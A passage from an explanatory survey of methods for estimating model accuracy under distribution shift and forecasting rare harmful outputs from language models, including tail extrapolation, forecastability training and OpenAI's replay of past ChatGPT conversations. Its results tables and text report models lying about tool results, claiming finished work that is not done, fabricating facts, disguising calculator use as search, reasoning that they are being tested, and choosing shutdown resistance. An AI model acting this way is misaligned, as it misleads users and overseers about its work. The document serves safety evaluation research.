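In the bottom row, the test images came only from the group on which models do worst, such as blond men in a test of hair colour. Models had learned to associate blond hair with women, so they misclassified these men with high confidence, which makes ATC underestimate the error. COT also fails because every image in such a group has the same correct label. A model that labels them all correctly departs from the usual mix of classes, so COT gives it a high estimated error. That would explain why COT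 ranked the models in almost exactly the reverse order.

The choice of models can also change how well a method appears to work. The nuclear norm is a score that rises when a model's predictions are confident and spread over many classes. On ImageNet-V2, its rank correlation with accuracy was 0.94 in the study by Deng and colleagues and 0.26 in ODP-Bench, which used a different collection of models. ATC's correlation was 0.99 in both studies on ImageNet-V2, but only 0.11 and 0.30 on the Camelyon17 tissue images.

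These correlations test only how well a method ranks models, so even a high one doesn't mean that the estimated accuracies are right.

### Replacing one assumption with another

ATC uses the same cut-off for every class, although a model may need to be more confident about one class than another to be equally reliable. *ALSA* (Liu, Baktashmotlagh and colleagues, 2025) instead estimates the probability that each answer is correct from the model's logits, the raw class scores that a network converts to probabilities. It places reference points, called anchors, among the logits of the validation examples. Each anchor raises or lowers the estimated probability that a nearby answer is correct, and training adjusts the anchors' positions, strength and reach to match the model's validation results. Examples too far from every anchor count as random guesses. The accuracy estimate is the average probability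 over the new examples.

This method drops the single cut-off but assumes that the same regions stay reliable after the shift. On Office-31, photographs of office objects from three sources, its average error was 7.8 points, compared with 41.6 for ATC. But ATC was better on ImageNet-V2, with an error of 0.8 points compared with 3.2.

Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation*, bring in an outside model, so that the estimate doesn't depend only on a model that may be confidently wrong. Their method, FRAP, has three steps:

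1. Rescale CLIP's class probabilities so that they match those of the tested model as closely as possible.
2. Average the two models' probabilities for each input, giving more weight to the more confident model.
3. Measure how well the tested model's probabilities match this average, and apply a cut-off chosen on validation data.

FRAP assumes that CLIP's output is informative about the new inputs. Across 18 tests, FRAP's average error was 6.5 points, compared with 6.7 for COTT and 8.5 for ATC. When Li and colleagues replaced CLIP's output with random probabilities, the error rose only to 8.1, so much of FRAP's accuracy doesn't come from CLIP. On shifted versions of the MNIST digits, FRAP's error was 12.4 points, compared with 2.0 for average confidence. CLIP's weakness on handwritten digits may be part of the reason.

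Leest and colleagues drop the assumption that a shift has only one source. They use maintenance records to find faults in the data, such as a customer table that failed to load, and reproduce those faults in old labelled data. They then apply importance weighting using only the measurements the faults left intact. In the subscriber example with missing data, their accuracy estimates were off by an average of 3.0 points, compared with 4.9 for ordinary importance weighting and 13.5 for assuming no change.

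This method assumes that the developer can detect the faults and that people with the same intact measurements behave as before. The researchers added the faults themselves, so they knew what to look for. In a simulated twelve-week deployment, their estimate missed a sharp drop in performance in a week when the share of subscribers who left almost doubled.

### What a small labelled sample adds

A random sample of labelled OOD examples measures accuracy directly, without any assumption about the type of shift. If it is large enough, it can also help a developer choose between assumptions. At the second clinic, accuracy was 82.1 percent assuming covariate shift and 85 percent assuming label shift. Testing 200 random patients for the infection would give a margin of error of about five points, which is too wide to distinguish the two.

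The two explanations differ much more in the infection rate they predict among coughing patients, which is 67 percent under covariate shift and 89 percent under label shift. If the clinic tests 50 coughing patients, it should expect about 33 infections under covariate shift and 44 under label shift. Under covariate shift, 44 or more infections would occur only about once in 2,000 times. Such a result would rule out the ordinary importance-weighted estimate, but it would not prove label shift, because a third explanation might also fit.

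Labels can also correct an estimate. Suppose 80 percent of 10,000 new inputs lie above a model's ATC cut-off, so the estimated accuracy is 80 percent. The developer labels 400 at random:

| | Labelled examples | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Above the cut-off | 320 | 240 |
| Below the cut-off | 80 | 24 |
| Total | 400 | 264 |

The measured accuracy is 66 percent, so ATC's estimate was 14 points too high. The unlabelled inputs still help a little, because they show what share of all inputs lies above the cut-off. Using that share reduces the margin of error from 4.6 points to 4.3, about as much as labelling another 70 examples would.

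Leest and colleagues give some evidence from real datasets, although they estimate a different quantity, which is how much accuracy a model would regain if engineers repaired a data fault. On twelve datasets with missing values, adding labels from the new data to the importance weights reduced the average error of this estimate from 0.47 to 0.27 points. Labels did not consistently improve their estimates of the gain in AUC.

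The sample has to come from real use, so before a release the developer needs a limited trial or inputs recorded from an earlier model. Labels can also arrive late. A bank, for example, may wait months to learn whether a borrower will default.

For a very accurate model, a few hundred labels can show that a forecast is wrong but are too few to estimate the error rate precisely. Suppose the forecast error rate is 1 percent and the developer finds nine errors in 300 labelled examples. The Clopper–Pearson interval runs from about 1.4 to 5.6 percent, so the forecast was almost certainly too low, but the highest plausible error rate is still four times the lowest.

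## Extrapolating to failures too rare to appear in the test

A few hundred labelled examples are too few to measure a 1 percent error rate precisely, and a chatbot's worst failures may be thousands of times rarer. A developer can run a model on 10,000 test prompts, see no failures, and still not know how many to expect when users send 100 million prompts a day.

### What a clean test rules out

Suppose the test prompts are independent random draws from the same source as the deployment prompts, and the failure rate is p. The chance of seeing no failures in n trials is then (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit on p is the rate at which this chance falls to 5 percent. For 10,000 trials,

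(1 − p)^10,000 = 0.05, so p ≈ 0.0003.

A test of 10,000 prompts with no failures is compatible with a failure rate as high as 3 in 10,000 uses, or 30,000 failures a day at 100 million daily uses. For any large number of prompts n, the upper limit on the failure rate after a test with no failures is about 3/n.

| Trials without a failure | Upper limit on the failure rate | Failures a day at 100 million uses |
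|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 3 in 1,000 | 300,000 |
| 10,000 | 3 in 10,000 | 30,000 |
| 1 million | 3 in 1 million | 300 |
| 300 million | 1 in 100 million | 1 |

The limit is an upper bound on the failure rate, not an estimate of it, and the true rate could be zero. It holds only if the grader catches every failure. If the grader misses half, the limit doubles.

*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) covers harmful outputs with probabilities between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion, where plain sampling takes too much computing. A developer would need about 3 billion replies, none of them harmful, to confirm that the rate is no higher than 1 in a billion.

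### A probability for every query

A yes-or-no grade gives little information about how close a model came to failing. Language models choose their words partly at random, so the same query can get a refusal one time and a harmful answer the next. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) gives each query an elicitation probability, which is the probability that a randomly sampled reply to it shows the behaviour in question. A model will usually pass a single test on a query with a probability of 1 in 5,000, but that query is still riskier than one with a probability of 1 in a billion.

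Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, show that a model can reply safely to a request once and still reply harmfully when sampled many times. They gave five small open models 313 harmful requests, without any tricks to bypass the models' safety training. When Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B always chose the most probable next token, each gave a harmful reply to 1.6 percent of the requests. After 10,000 random replies per request, Llama had given at least one harmful reply to 74 percent of them and Qwen to 64 percent.

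Sampling 10,000 replies to every query is expensive. Angell and colleagues reduce the cost by sampling from an altered version of the model that gives harmful replies more often, then correcting for the alteration. The correction is a form of importance weighting. Each harmful reply counts as

(its probability under the original model) / (its probability under the altered model).

Suppose 100 of 500 replies from the altered model are harmful, and each is 2,000 times as probable there as under the original. Together they count as 100/2,000 = 0.05 failures in 500 replies, so the original model's estimated failure rate is 1 in 10,000. Plain sampling would need 10,000 replies on average to find one such failure. In tests, this method matched the results of plain sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer replies. It requires access to the model's internals, and errors by the automated grader carry over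 into the estimates.

### Extending the tail

In a large deployment, much of the risk often comes from the few queries with the highest elicitation probabilities. Jones and colleagues forecast how high those probabilities will be from the highest ones in a much smaller test. They write Q(n) for the elicitation probability that one query in n reaches or exceeds, and use it to forecast three quantities:

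- **Worst-query risk** is the highest elicitation probability among n deployment queries. The forecast is Q(n).
- **Behaviour frequency** is the share of queries whose elicitation probability exceeds a chosen threshold τ. The forecast is 1/n′, where n′ is the number for which Q(n′) = τ.
- **Aggregate risk** is the probability of at least one failure when the model replies once to each of n queries. If the queries have elicitation probabilities p₁, …, pₙ, it is 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ).

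Aggregate risk is the measure most closely related to an ordinary failure rate. When it is small, it is about n times the failure rate, which is the average elicitation probability.

The forecast takes five steps:

1. Estimate the elicitation probability p of every test query.
2. Convert it to a score, ψ = −ln(−ln p), which is higher for riskier queries.
3. Take the ten highest scores. For each, estimate S, the share of all queries that score higher. In a test of 1,000 queries, S is about 1/1,000 for the highest score and 10/1,000 for the tenth.
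4. Fit a straight line, ln S = aψ + b, to these ten points.
5. Find the score at which S = 1/n, which is ψ = −(ln n + b)/a, and convert it back to a probability: Q(n) = exp(−exp(−ψ)).

Suppose a test of 1,000 queries produces no failures, and the fitted line has a = −10.32 and b = −31.70. For 100,000 deployment queries, ln n is 11.51, so the score is −(11.51 − 31.70)/(−10.32) = −1.956. That corresponds to a probability of about 0.00085. The same line gives:

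| Number of queries | Forecast worst-query risk |
|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 1,000 | 1 in 63,000 |
| 10,000 | 1 in 6,900 |
| 100,000 | 1 in 1,200 |
| 1,000,000 | 1 in 290 |

The first two rows are within the range of the test, and the others are extrapolations. As powers of ten, the probability is 10⁻⁶ for 100 queries and 10^−4.8 for 1,000, and every further tenfold increase in queries multiplies the exponent by 0.8. This is the power law that Jones and colleagues report between the logarithm of the highest probabilities and the number of queries.

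For a threshold of 1 in 1,000, the behaviour frequency in this example is about 1 query in 128,000. To find the aggregate risk for 100,000 queries, a developer would add up the probabilities along the line. The 1,000 riskiest queries contribute about 0.01 in total, so the chance of at least one failure is about 1 percent, more than ten times the worst-query risk.

Extreme value theory, the statistics of record floods and similar events, gives some reason to expect a straight line. Under fairly general conditions, the maximum of many random draws follows one of three types of distribution. For one of them, the Gumbel distribution, ln S is nearly a linear function of the score far out in the tail. Jones and colleagues argue that elicitation scores should be of this type, by analogy with how regularly language models improve with more training. This argument is plausible but unproven, so the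 case for the method rests mainly on its results.

### How accurate the forecasts were

Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for dangerous chemical and biological information. For each of 19 substances, they had a language model write 100,000 queries, then used up to 1,000 as a test set and up to 90,000 others as a simulated deployment. In most of these experiments, they measured the probability of one fixed harmful sentence, or of a key word in it, because they could calculate that without sampling replies.

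In forecasts from 900 queries to 90,000, the predicted worst-query risk was within a factor of ten of the true value 86 percent of the time. Across all combinations of test size, deployment size and model, that figure was 72 percent. The table gives average errors in orders of magnitude, so an error of 1 means a factor of ten. The baseline fits a bell curve to all the test scores instead of a line to the ten highest.

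| Quantity | Tail method | Baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Worst-query risk | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Behaviour frequency | 0.8 | 3.7 |
| Aggregate risk | 1.3 | 2.5 |

The tail method is clearly better than the baseline, but its average error of 1.7 orders of magnitude is a factor of 50. If 72 percent of forecasts were within one order of magnitude, the rest must have missed by more than three on average. Many of these probabilities were extremely small, and the average absolute error was below 0.02. But with a miss of three orders of magnitude, a system forecast to fail once a year could fail several times a day.

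The probability of a fixed sentence also doesn't count other wordings that give the same information. In a smaller experiment on Claude 3.5 Haiku, Jones and colleagues sampled whole replies and checked whether each contained a key word. Forecasts for up to 10,000 queries had an average error of 0.17 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 1.5. Using the highest probability in the test set as the forecast gave an error of 0.47. When no test query had an elicitation probability above 50 percent but a deployment query did, the method predicted this three times out of four.

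They also tested the method on ordinary use. They wrote about 100,000 sets of instructions for an AI assistant doing jobs such as sales or medicine. They then asked the assistant multiple-choice questions in which one answer was a misaligned action, such as resisting a shutdown. The method's forecasts of the highest probability of choosing that answer were off by 0.05 on average, compared with 0.12 for the baseline. When no test instructions had raised the probability above 0.5, which is when a developer would most need a forecast, the method's average error was 0.14 and the baseline's was 0.18. An assistant's answers to such questions may differ from what it does in real work.

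All these forecasts covered deployments at most a thousand times as large as the test. Jones and colleagues expect the method to extend to billions of queries, but nobody can check that in advance without running billions of queries.

### Where the errors come from

Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, work out why the forecasts miss. They compare the forecast with the highest score in the deployment set and show that, apart from a remainder,

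forecast − actual highest score = rank term + curvature term − occupancy term.

The rank term is noise from using only a few test scores. The method treats the highest of 1,000 test scores as the level that 1 query in 1,000 exceeds, but that score's true position is random and, on average, further out in the tail. The same is true to a lesser extent of the other top scores, so the fitted line tends to be too steep and the forecast too high. With ten scores and a perfectly straight tail, the average error for a deployment 100 times the size of the test equals the error from forecasting for a deployment 4.6 times larger than the real one. At 1,000 times the size, the factor is 9.6.

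This bias may help explain why Jones and colleagues' forecasts underestimated the worst-query risk only 34 percent of the time. The bias errs on the side of caution, but Schwarzer and Niekum warn against relying on it as a safety margin because its size depends on the tail. Assigning positions to the test scores differently can remove the average bias, but not the random variation.

The curvature term arises when the tail is not straight. The forecast is too high if the scores rise more slowly than the line as queries become rarer, and too low if they rise faster.

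The occupancy term is the dangerous one because it can make the forecast far too low. It appears when a rare, high-risk kind of query occurs in deployment but not in the test, so the ten highest test scores come only from the common kinds.

Schwarzer and Niekum found serious under-prediction on real prompts. They took prompts from conversations marked as toxic in WildChat, a public collection of chatbot logs, and scored each one by the probability that the model would begin its reply with an offensive word. The forecast of the highest deployment score was too low for all eleven models they tried, which ranged from 270 million to 32 billion parameters. In one example, chosen to show a large error, the forecast from 250 test prompts was 1.8 orders of magnitude below the highest score among 2,050 deployment prompts. Both sets were random samples of the same prompts, so a forecast can seriously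 underestimate the risk even when the test prompts come from the right source.

### Training the model to be easier to forecast

If a model's behaviour on common queries carries little information about its behaviour on rare ones, no forecasting formula can make up for it. Schwarzer and Niekum therefore propose changing the model. At each step of fine-tuning, they split a large set of queries at random into a small test set and a large deployment set, fit the line to the highest test scores and measure how far it misses the highest deployment scores. The forecastability loss is

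loss = Σ wⱼ × (forecast of the j-th highest deployment score − its actual value)².

The sum covers the deployment scores beyond the range of the test, and the weights wⱼ give each order of magnitude of deployment size equal importance. Training adjusts the model to reduce this loss.

A model could also become more predictable by becoming more dangerous. In one run without a safeguard and with a fixed split of the queries, the squared forecast error fell from 2.9 to 0.33, but the model's highest probability of failure rose from about 11 percent to over 50 percent. The main version of the method therefore leaves out any part of an adjustment that would reduce the error by raising a query's risk score.

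Schwarzer and Niekum tested this version in two artificial settings. In one, a small language model had to keep a password secret, and about 0.3 percent of the prompts were much better than the rest at extracting it. In the other, a program moved through a grid, and about 0.15 percent of the grid's layouts contained traps. The table shows the factor by which the squared forecast error fell on new passwords or layouts. Direct safety training lowers the risk scores without regard to the forecast, and calibration corrects the forecast using past errors.

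| Method | Password game | Grid with traps |
|---|---|---|
| Calibration only | Less than 6 | 6 |
| Direct safety training | Less than 6 | 15 |
| Forecastability training | About 60 | 14 |
| Forecastability training and calibration | About 75 | 52 |

A 60-fold reduction in squared error is about an eightfold reduction in the error itself. In the password game, forecastability training lowered the highest leak probability about as much as direct safety training did. On the grid, the two methods reduced forecast error equally well until the researchers added calibration, which raised the reduction from direct training only to 26-fold.

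On the toxic WildChat prompts, the first attempts at training ruined the model's replies. A version of the training designed to change the model as little as possible kept the replies normal and reduced the forecast's squared error by a factor of 3.2. The forecast improved on 33 of 40 held-out sets of prompts.

Training against a risk score can also make the score less meaningful. In the password game, the score measured only the first token of a reply, so a model might have learned to leak the password later in the reply. Schwarzer and Niekum checked this by sampling 8,064 longer replies from each of several models. The original model leaked the password in 388 replies, and the trained models never leaked it. They have not tried the method on models with more than 8 billion parameters, and the method needs a deployment-sized set of queries for training. It would be most useful to a developer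 who has to make many forecasts from small tests.

### Kinds of query that the test never sampled

In the earlier example with 1,000 test queries, 100,000 deployment queries and a forecast aggregate risk of 1 percent, suppose that 1 query in 10,000 is of a special kind on which the model fails 5 percent of the time. The test has a 90 percent chance of containing no such query, in which case the developer could not detect the risk from the ten highest test scores. The deployment will contain about ten such queries, so the chance of at least one failure among them is about 39 percent.

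The limit from a clean test still holds in this case. The special queries add 5 failures per million uses, well below the limit of 3 in 1,000 from 1,000 clean trials. That limit covers rare kinds of query that did not come up in the test, provided they come from the same source as the test queries. The tail forecast implies a failure rate of about 1 in 10 million. It is far more precise only because it assumes that the unsampled queries continue the pattern of the sampled ones.

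Neither method covers kinds of query that are missing from the test source. Jones and colleagues assume that test and deployment queries come from the same distribution, and do not study shifts between them. They suggest drawing test queries from past use or a small trial release, but add that users may adapt their queries to the model or find new uses for it.

Small changes in wording can change how likely a model is to give a harmful reply. Angell and colleagues had a language model rewrite 309 harmful requests in 25 ways each, without trying to make them more effective at getting harmful replies. For one request, the riskiest rewrite raised Llama-3.1-8B's probability of a harmful reply from about 1 in 8 million to 28 percent. Using a random 30 percent of the rewrites, they accurately predicted the highest risk among the other 70 percent. But a random split puts versions of almost every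 request in both groups, so this does not test whether the predictions would hold for a new kind of request.

Schwarzer and Niekum did test one such shift. In the password game, they drew the test prompts only from the mildest family and the deployment prompts from the other families. The original model's squared forecast error rose from 3.1 to 13.8. Forecastability training reduced it by a factor of about 59, but only because the training included the same shift. A developer who can sample the new kind of query can train for it or add it to the test.

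Schwarzer and Niekum prove that two sources can be almost identical by standard measures of distance and still have very different tails, so checking that they look alike overall is not enough. In their construction, only 2 of every n queries are of the new kind, where n is the number of queries in the deployment, but the score that 1 query in n exceeds can differ between the sources by any chosen amount. In a deployment of 100 million queries, a classifier trained to tell the sources apart would have almost no chance of detecting the two new ones.

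A developer who can put an upper limit on how much more common risky queries will become has a better option. If queries above every high risk level are at most ten times as common in deployment as in the test source, the developer can forecast as if there were ten times as many queries. In the example, this raises the worst-query risk for 100,000 queries from 1 in 1,200 to 1 in 290. The adjustment accounts for a shift towards risky queries that the test source already contains, but no multiple can account for risk levels that the source's queries never reach.

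## Replaying past conversations with an unreleased model

A forecast from test prompts covers only the kinds of use found in the source of those prompts. For developers who already run a chatbot, records of what users ask it are a good source. Williams and colleagues at OpenAI took past ChatGPT conversations, had an unreleased model write the next reply, and counted the failures. They call this deployment simulation. After the model was released, they compared the forecast failure rates with the real ones.

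### The five steps

1. Pick user messages at random from recent conversations with the current model. Keep each conversation up to and including that message, and delete the rest.
2. Have the unreleased model write the next reply, in conditions as close as possible to those of the real service.
3. Search the new replies automatically for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has listed yet.
4. Fix the instructions for an automated grader for each kind of misbehaviour. The share of replies that it flags is the forecast.
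5. After release, run the same graders on real conversations with the new model and compare the rates.

Suppose a user asked the old model to plan a trip and then asked about hotel prices. The new model receives both messages and the old model's travel plan, and writes only the answer about prices. The simulation stops there, so it misses anything that would have gone wrong later in the conversation. In preliminary experiments, simulating several turns did not noticeably improve the estimates.

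The study used about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026 with GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. All four were "Thinking" versions, which write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. The researchers simulated the release of each of the last three models using conversations with its predecessor.

### Twenty kinds of misbehaviour

The table lists the 20 categories and GPT-5.4's results, in failures per 100,000 replies. The first eleven categories are disallowed content, and the other nine are mostly forms of deception or shirking.

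| Category | GPT-5.2, observed | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual content | 88.7 | 92.1 | 110.2 |
| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Emotional reliance (encouraging harmful dependence) | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Help with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Graphic violence | 11.4 | 11.5 | 13.7 |
| Sexual content involving minors | 7.2 | 7.9 | 12.3 |
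| Help with non-violent wrongdoing | 13.3 | 12.0 | 11.4 |
| Mental health (reinforcing delusions or mania) | 3.5 | 3.1 | 5.2 |
| Extremism | 0.9 | 1.3 | 4.6 |
| Self-harm | 5.1 | 5.5 | 3.7 |
| Fabricated facts (contradicted by the model's own reasoning) | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Claiming to have finished work that it has not | 256.0 | 281.2 | 259.1 |
| Concealing uncertainty | 244.0 | 339.0 | 246.8 |
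| Lying about tools or their results | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Calculator hacking (using the browser as a calculator while pretending to search) | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |
| Claiming real-world experiences | 49.0 | 15.4 | 34.5 |
| Confirmation hacking (asking needless questions instead of doing the task) | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Claiming to work in the background | 16.0 | 12.1 | 8.3 |
| Reasoning that it is being tested | 10.3 | 2.7 | 2.2 |

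GPT-5 Thinking graded both the simulated and the real replies. For the last nine categories, it also read the chain of thought.

### In what sense the forecasts were blind

Williams and colleagues registered their first GPT-5.4 forecasts on 6 March 2026, before the model's release. After the release they made the simulation more realistic, and on 20 April they registered the new forecasts shown in the table. The real conversations used to check these forecasts had already taken place, between 12 and 26 March, but nobody on the team looked at the results until 21 April. The new forecasts used the same categories, measurement period and statistical tests as the first ones.

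The team made its forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 when real data from those releases was already available, so these forecasts are weaker evidence that the method would work in advance.

### Whether a failure becomes more or less common

Williams and colleagues compared their method with Challenging Prompts, a test that OpenAI reports in its system cards (the safety documents it publishes with new models). The test uses real user prompts that earlier models answered badly. It covers nine of the disallowed-content categories, which gives 27 changes over the three releases.

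In 13 of those changes, the real rate rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5. Replay predicted the direction correctly for 12 of them, and the hard prompts did so for 7. Replay's one wrong prediction was for sexual content in GPT-5.2, where it forecast a fall but the real rate rose from 53.0 to 88.7 per 100,000. Across all 20 categories, replay predicted the direction correctly for 84 percent of changes this large.

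Three of the hard prompts' six mistakes were on extremism. No model failed any of the extremism prompts, so the test predicted no change each time, but the real rate rose 18-fold, fell by more than half, then rose more than fivefold. Replay got all three right. It uses far more conversations, so it can detect changes in failures too rare to show up in the hard prompts.

On the 14 smaller changes, replay was right 8 times and the hard prompts 9 times, so neither did much better than chance. The 13 large changes are also a small sample. Only four of them involved GPT-5.4, the release with blinded forecasts. Replay got all four right, and the hard prompts got two right.

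### Why a high correlation did not beat a simple guess

The forecast and observed rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale across 60 pairs of category and release. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), the public summary of the study, reports a median error of a factor of 1.5. If the real rate is 10 in 100,000, a typical forecast would be about 15 or 7 in 100,000.

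A developer can also forecast without simulation, by assuming that each failure will be as common as it was with the previous model. Williams and colleagues preregistered the hypothesis that replay would beat this assumption, but the results did not support it.

The correlation is high mainly because some failures are much more common than others. GPT-5.4's observed rates run from 2.2 to 322.3 per 100,000, and failures that were common with GPT-5.2 were mostly still common with GPT-5.4. Any forecast that preserves this broad order will have a high correlation. For the 20 GPT-5.4 rates in the table, the correlation on a logarithmic scale is about 0.88 for the replay forecasts and 0.87 for the GPT-5.2 rates. The median error is about a factor of 1.5 for both.

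The registered test scored each forecast by how improbable it made the observed results. For a forecast rate p and K failures in N replies, the score is

−[K ln p + (N − K) ln(1 − p)] / N,

and lower is better. This score gives a lot of weight to common failures. On fabricated facts, the forecast was too low by a factor of 2.5, and its score was worse than that of the old rate by 0.00100. On calculator hacking, it was too low by a factor of 21, but the difference in score was only 0.00057, because the failure is much rarer. Replay's best result was on lying about tools, where it correctly forecast a threefold rise and its score was better by 0.00097. Those three categories largely decided the total. Replay had the better score in 11 of the 20 categories but a slightly worse average.

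The p-values below give the chance of a result at least this favourable to replay if neither method were better.

| Stage | Replay against unchanged rates | Replay against hard prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasts of 6 March | 0.64 | 0.13 |
| Forecasts of 20 April | 0.20 | 0.006 |
| After corrections | 0.66 | 0.047 |

Williams and colleagues made two corrections after seeing the results. They had entered GPT-5.2's rate for fabricated facts as 74 instead of 267.7, which made the assumption of unchanged rates look worse than it was. They also found an error in the rates estimated from hard prompts, and fixing it made those estimates more accurate. They therefore say that the final 0.047 should not count as confirmation.

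For each category, a line fitted through the results of just three earlier models converted hard-prompt scores into rates. GPT-5.4 passed every hard prompt on non-violent wrongdoing, so the line predicted a rate of 0.7 per 100,000. The actual rate was 11.4, and replay had forecast 12.0.

Replay did better where rates changed more. Its estimate was closer to the new rate than the old rate was in 8 of the 11 categories that changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but in only 3 of the other 9. Developers most need to know about large changes, but looking only at those categories favours replay, because they are the ones in which the old rate was a poor forecast, and nobody knows before release which ones they will be.

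### A miss by a factor of 21

Calculator hacking, in which a model uses its browser tool to do arithmetic but behaves as though it had looked something up, first appeared in GPT-5.1. Replay predicted that the rate would fall from 11.0 cases per 100,000 replies in GPT-5.2 to 1.7 in GPT-5.4, but it tripled to 35.2.

The forecast error is too large to be due to chance. A replay of 200,000 conversations should contain about 70 cases at the observed rate but only three or four at the forecast rate.

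To find the cause, Williams and colleagues also replayed GPT-5.4's own conversations with GPT-5.4. This separates the error into two factors:

forecast / observed = (forecast / same-model replay) × (same-model replay / observed).

The first factor measures the effect of using conversations with GPT-5.2 instead of GPT-5.4. The second measures how far the replay differs from the real service, since both use the same model and conversations. The two can offset each other, for example if old conversations make a failure look twice as common and the replay makes it look half as common.

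With a perfect replay environment, the largest error in any category would have been a factor of about 2.5. The calculator-hacking estimate was off by a factor of 21, so the replay environment must account for a factor of at least 8 (21/2.5). Williams and colleagues suspect the main cause was that they generated replies with different software from the real service, a problem they have since fixed. Calculator hacking involves a browser, so a replay that handles the browser differently could easily suppress it.

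This is fairly good news for the method, because engineers can improve a replay environment before release but cannot obtain future conversations. Still, a developer who saw only the forecast could not have told that this number was so much worse than the others. A same-model replay of the previous release can reveal some of these problems in advance, because it uses only data the developer already has.

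Changes in the conversations mattered less but were not negligible. The median category varied more from week to week within one model's deployment than between one model and the next. Some of that variation may come from changes OpenAI made to the models' standing instructions during deployment. Williams and colleagues used conversations from a long period to get a broad range, but they now think using only the most recent ones might work better.

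### The search for new kinds of failure

Counting works only for failures that someone has thought to define. Williams and colleagues ran their automated search on simulated GPT-5.1 replies and found that it would have discovered calculator hacking before release. Calculator hacking was the only significant new misalignment they knew of in ChatGPT conversations over the period. This result is encouraging, but it covers only one fairly common failure, and the test was retrospective.

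For GPT-5.4, the researchers predicted that no new kind of misaligned behaviour would occur at a rate of about 3 per 100,000 conversations or more. A search of about 700,000 real conversations found none. A behaviour at that rate should occur about 20 times in the sample, and the chance of it occurring fewer than 10 times is about 0.5 percent. The conclusion assumes that the search finds any behaviour that occurs at least ten times, which the researchers did not prove.

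### Simulated tools for coding agents

Replaying a chat is much simpler than replaying the work of a coding agent, a model that edits files and runs commands for its user. One task can involve hundreds of tool calls, and their results depend on files and online services that may have changed since. An unreleased model acting on the live systems could also delete data or leak secrets.

Williams and colleagues had a second language model play the part of the tools. When the agent runs a command, this simulator writes a plausible result. They gave it four kinds of help:

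- the original conversation, so that an identical command can get an identical result;
- a copy of the code as it was at the time, in which it can run commands that need no outside connection;
- a searchable collection of past tool calls and their results;
- read-only access to network services.

The test of the simulator used about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI staff. A GPT-5.4 judge compared the real and simulated continuations of a session and had to pick the real one. It picked the simulated one 11.6 percent of the time when the simulator had no extra help and 49.5 percent of the time when the simulator had all four kinds of help, close to the 50 percent expected from guessing.

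A convincing simulation may still give the wrong failure rates. Better evidence is that GPT-5.4's failure rates were similar in simulated and real sessions. But replaying sessions with the same model is the easiest case, because the model tends to issue the same commands as before and the simulator can copy the recorded results. If a new model does something its predecessor never did, such as searching for a password, the simulator has no recorded result to copy and must generate one. New kinds of failure are also most likely to appear in these cases.

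### Public conversations as a substitute

Outside researchers can't repeat the main study, because ChatGPT conversations are private. Williams and colleagues therefore also tried their method on WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. In 2023 and 2024, its users agreed to share their conversations in return for free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.

Replaying 100,000 WildChat conversations with GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 predicted failure rates with an average error of a factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for recent ChatGPT conversations. The WildChat replays also correctly predicted 63.9 percent of the time which of two models would have the lower rate of a given failure. This is better than chance but not reliable enough to choose between models.

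Outsiders usually can't see a model's chain of thought either. Hiding it from the grader raised the average error on the misalignment categories from a factor of 2.5 to a factor of 3.1, but the difference was not statistically significant.

*Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) extended the test to five OpenAI models. Across categories and models, the correlation between WildChat rates and real rates was 0.65, but much of that could again come from some failures being more common than others. To remove this effect, Sheahan and Carroll also ranked the models within each category. The average rank correlation between the WildChat and real rankings was 0.57, so the old conversations contain some information about how the models differ.

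WildChat did much worse on six categories that Sheahan and Carroll associate with agents, such as lying about tools and claiming to work in the background. Raw errors were about 37 times as large on these categories as on the others. About two thirds of the sampled conversations had at most two user messages, and 3 percent contained only a greeting. Such conversations give a model few opportunities to misreport its work on a long task.

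Sheahan and Carroll also used 10,000 WildChat prompts to compare 15 models from four companies, with GPT-5.4 judging whether each reply was misaligned in any way. For the 11 models that also had scores from Petri, an Anthropic tool that tests models in invented high-stakes scenarios, the two rankings were almost identical, with a rank correlation of 0.97. This agreement doesn't validate the failure rates of other companies' models, because the comparison included no data on their real use. They suggest that both tests may mostly measure the general quality of a model's replies.

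### Forecasts in later system cards

OpenAI now publishes such forecasts when it releases a model. Outsiders could check them if the company later published comparable real rates. In the card for GPT-5.4, it estimated that 99.9534 percent of replies would comply with its harassment policy, or about 47 violations per 100,000. The study's revised forecast was 36.5 per 100,000 and the observed rate was 63.4, so the earlier, supposedly less realistic simulation was closer in this category. The comparison is rough because the measurement methods may have changed in between.

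OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) forecast a harassment rate of 56 per 100,000 and warned that some of its estimates had significant biases. Three months later, OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) said the company could not fairly check those forecasts because it had since changed its simulation too much. The new card forecast 8.6 harassment violations per 100,000 for GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest GPT-5.6 model. It also reports no significant difference in harassment between GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, so most of the drop in the forecast probably comes from changes in how OpenAI measures harassment.

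The GPT-5.6 card includes a same-model replay of GPT-5.5. The median error was a factor of 1.2 for disallowed content and 1.5 for misalignment, and several of the misalignment errors were too large to be noise. The comparison tests the replay environment but not whether users will make different requests of the new model.

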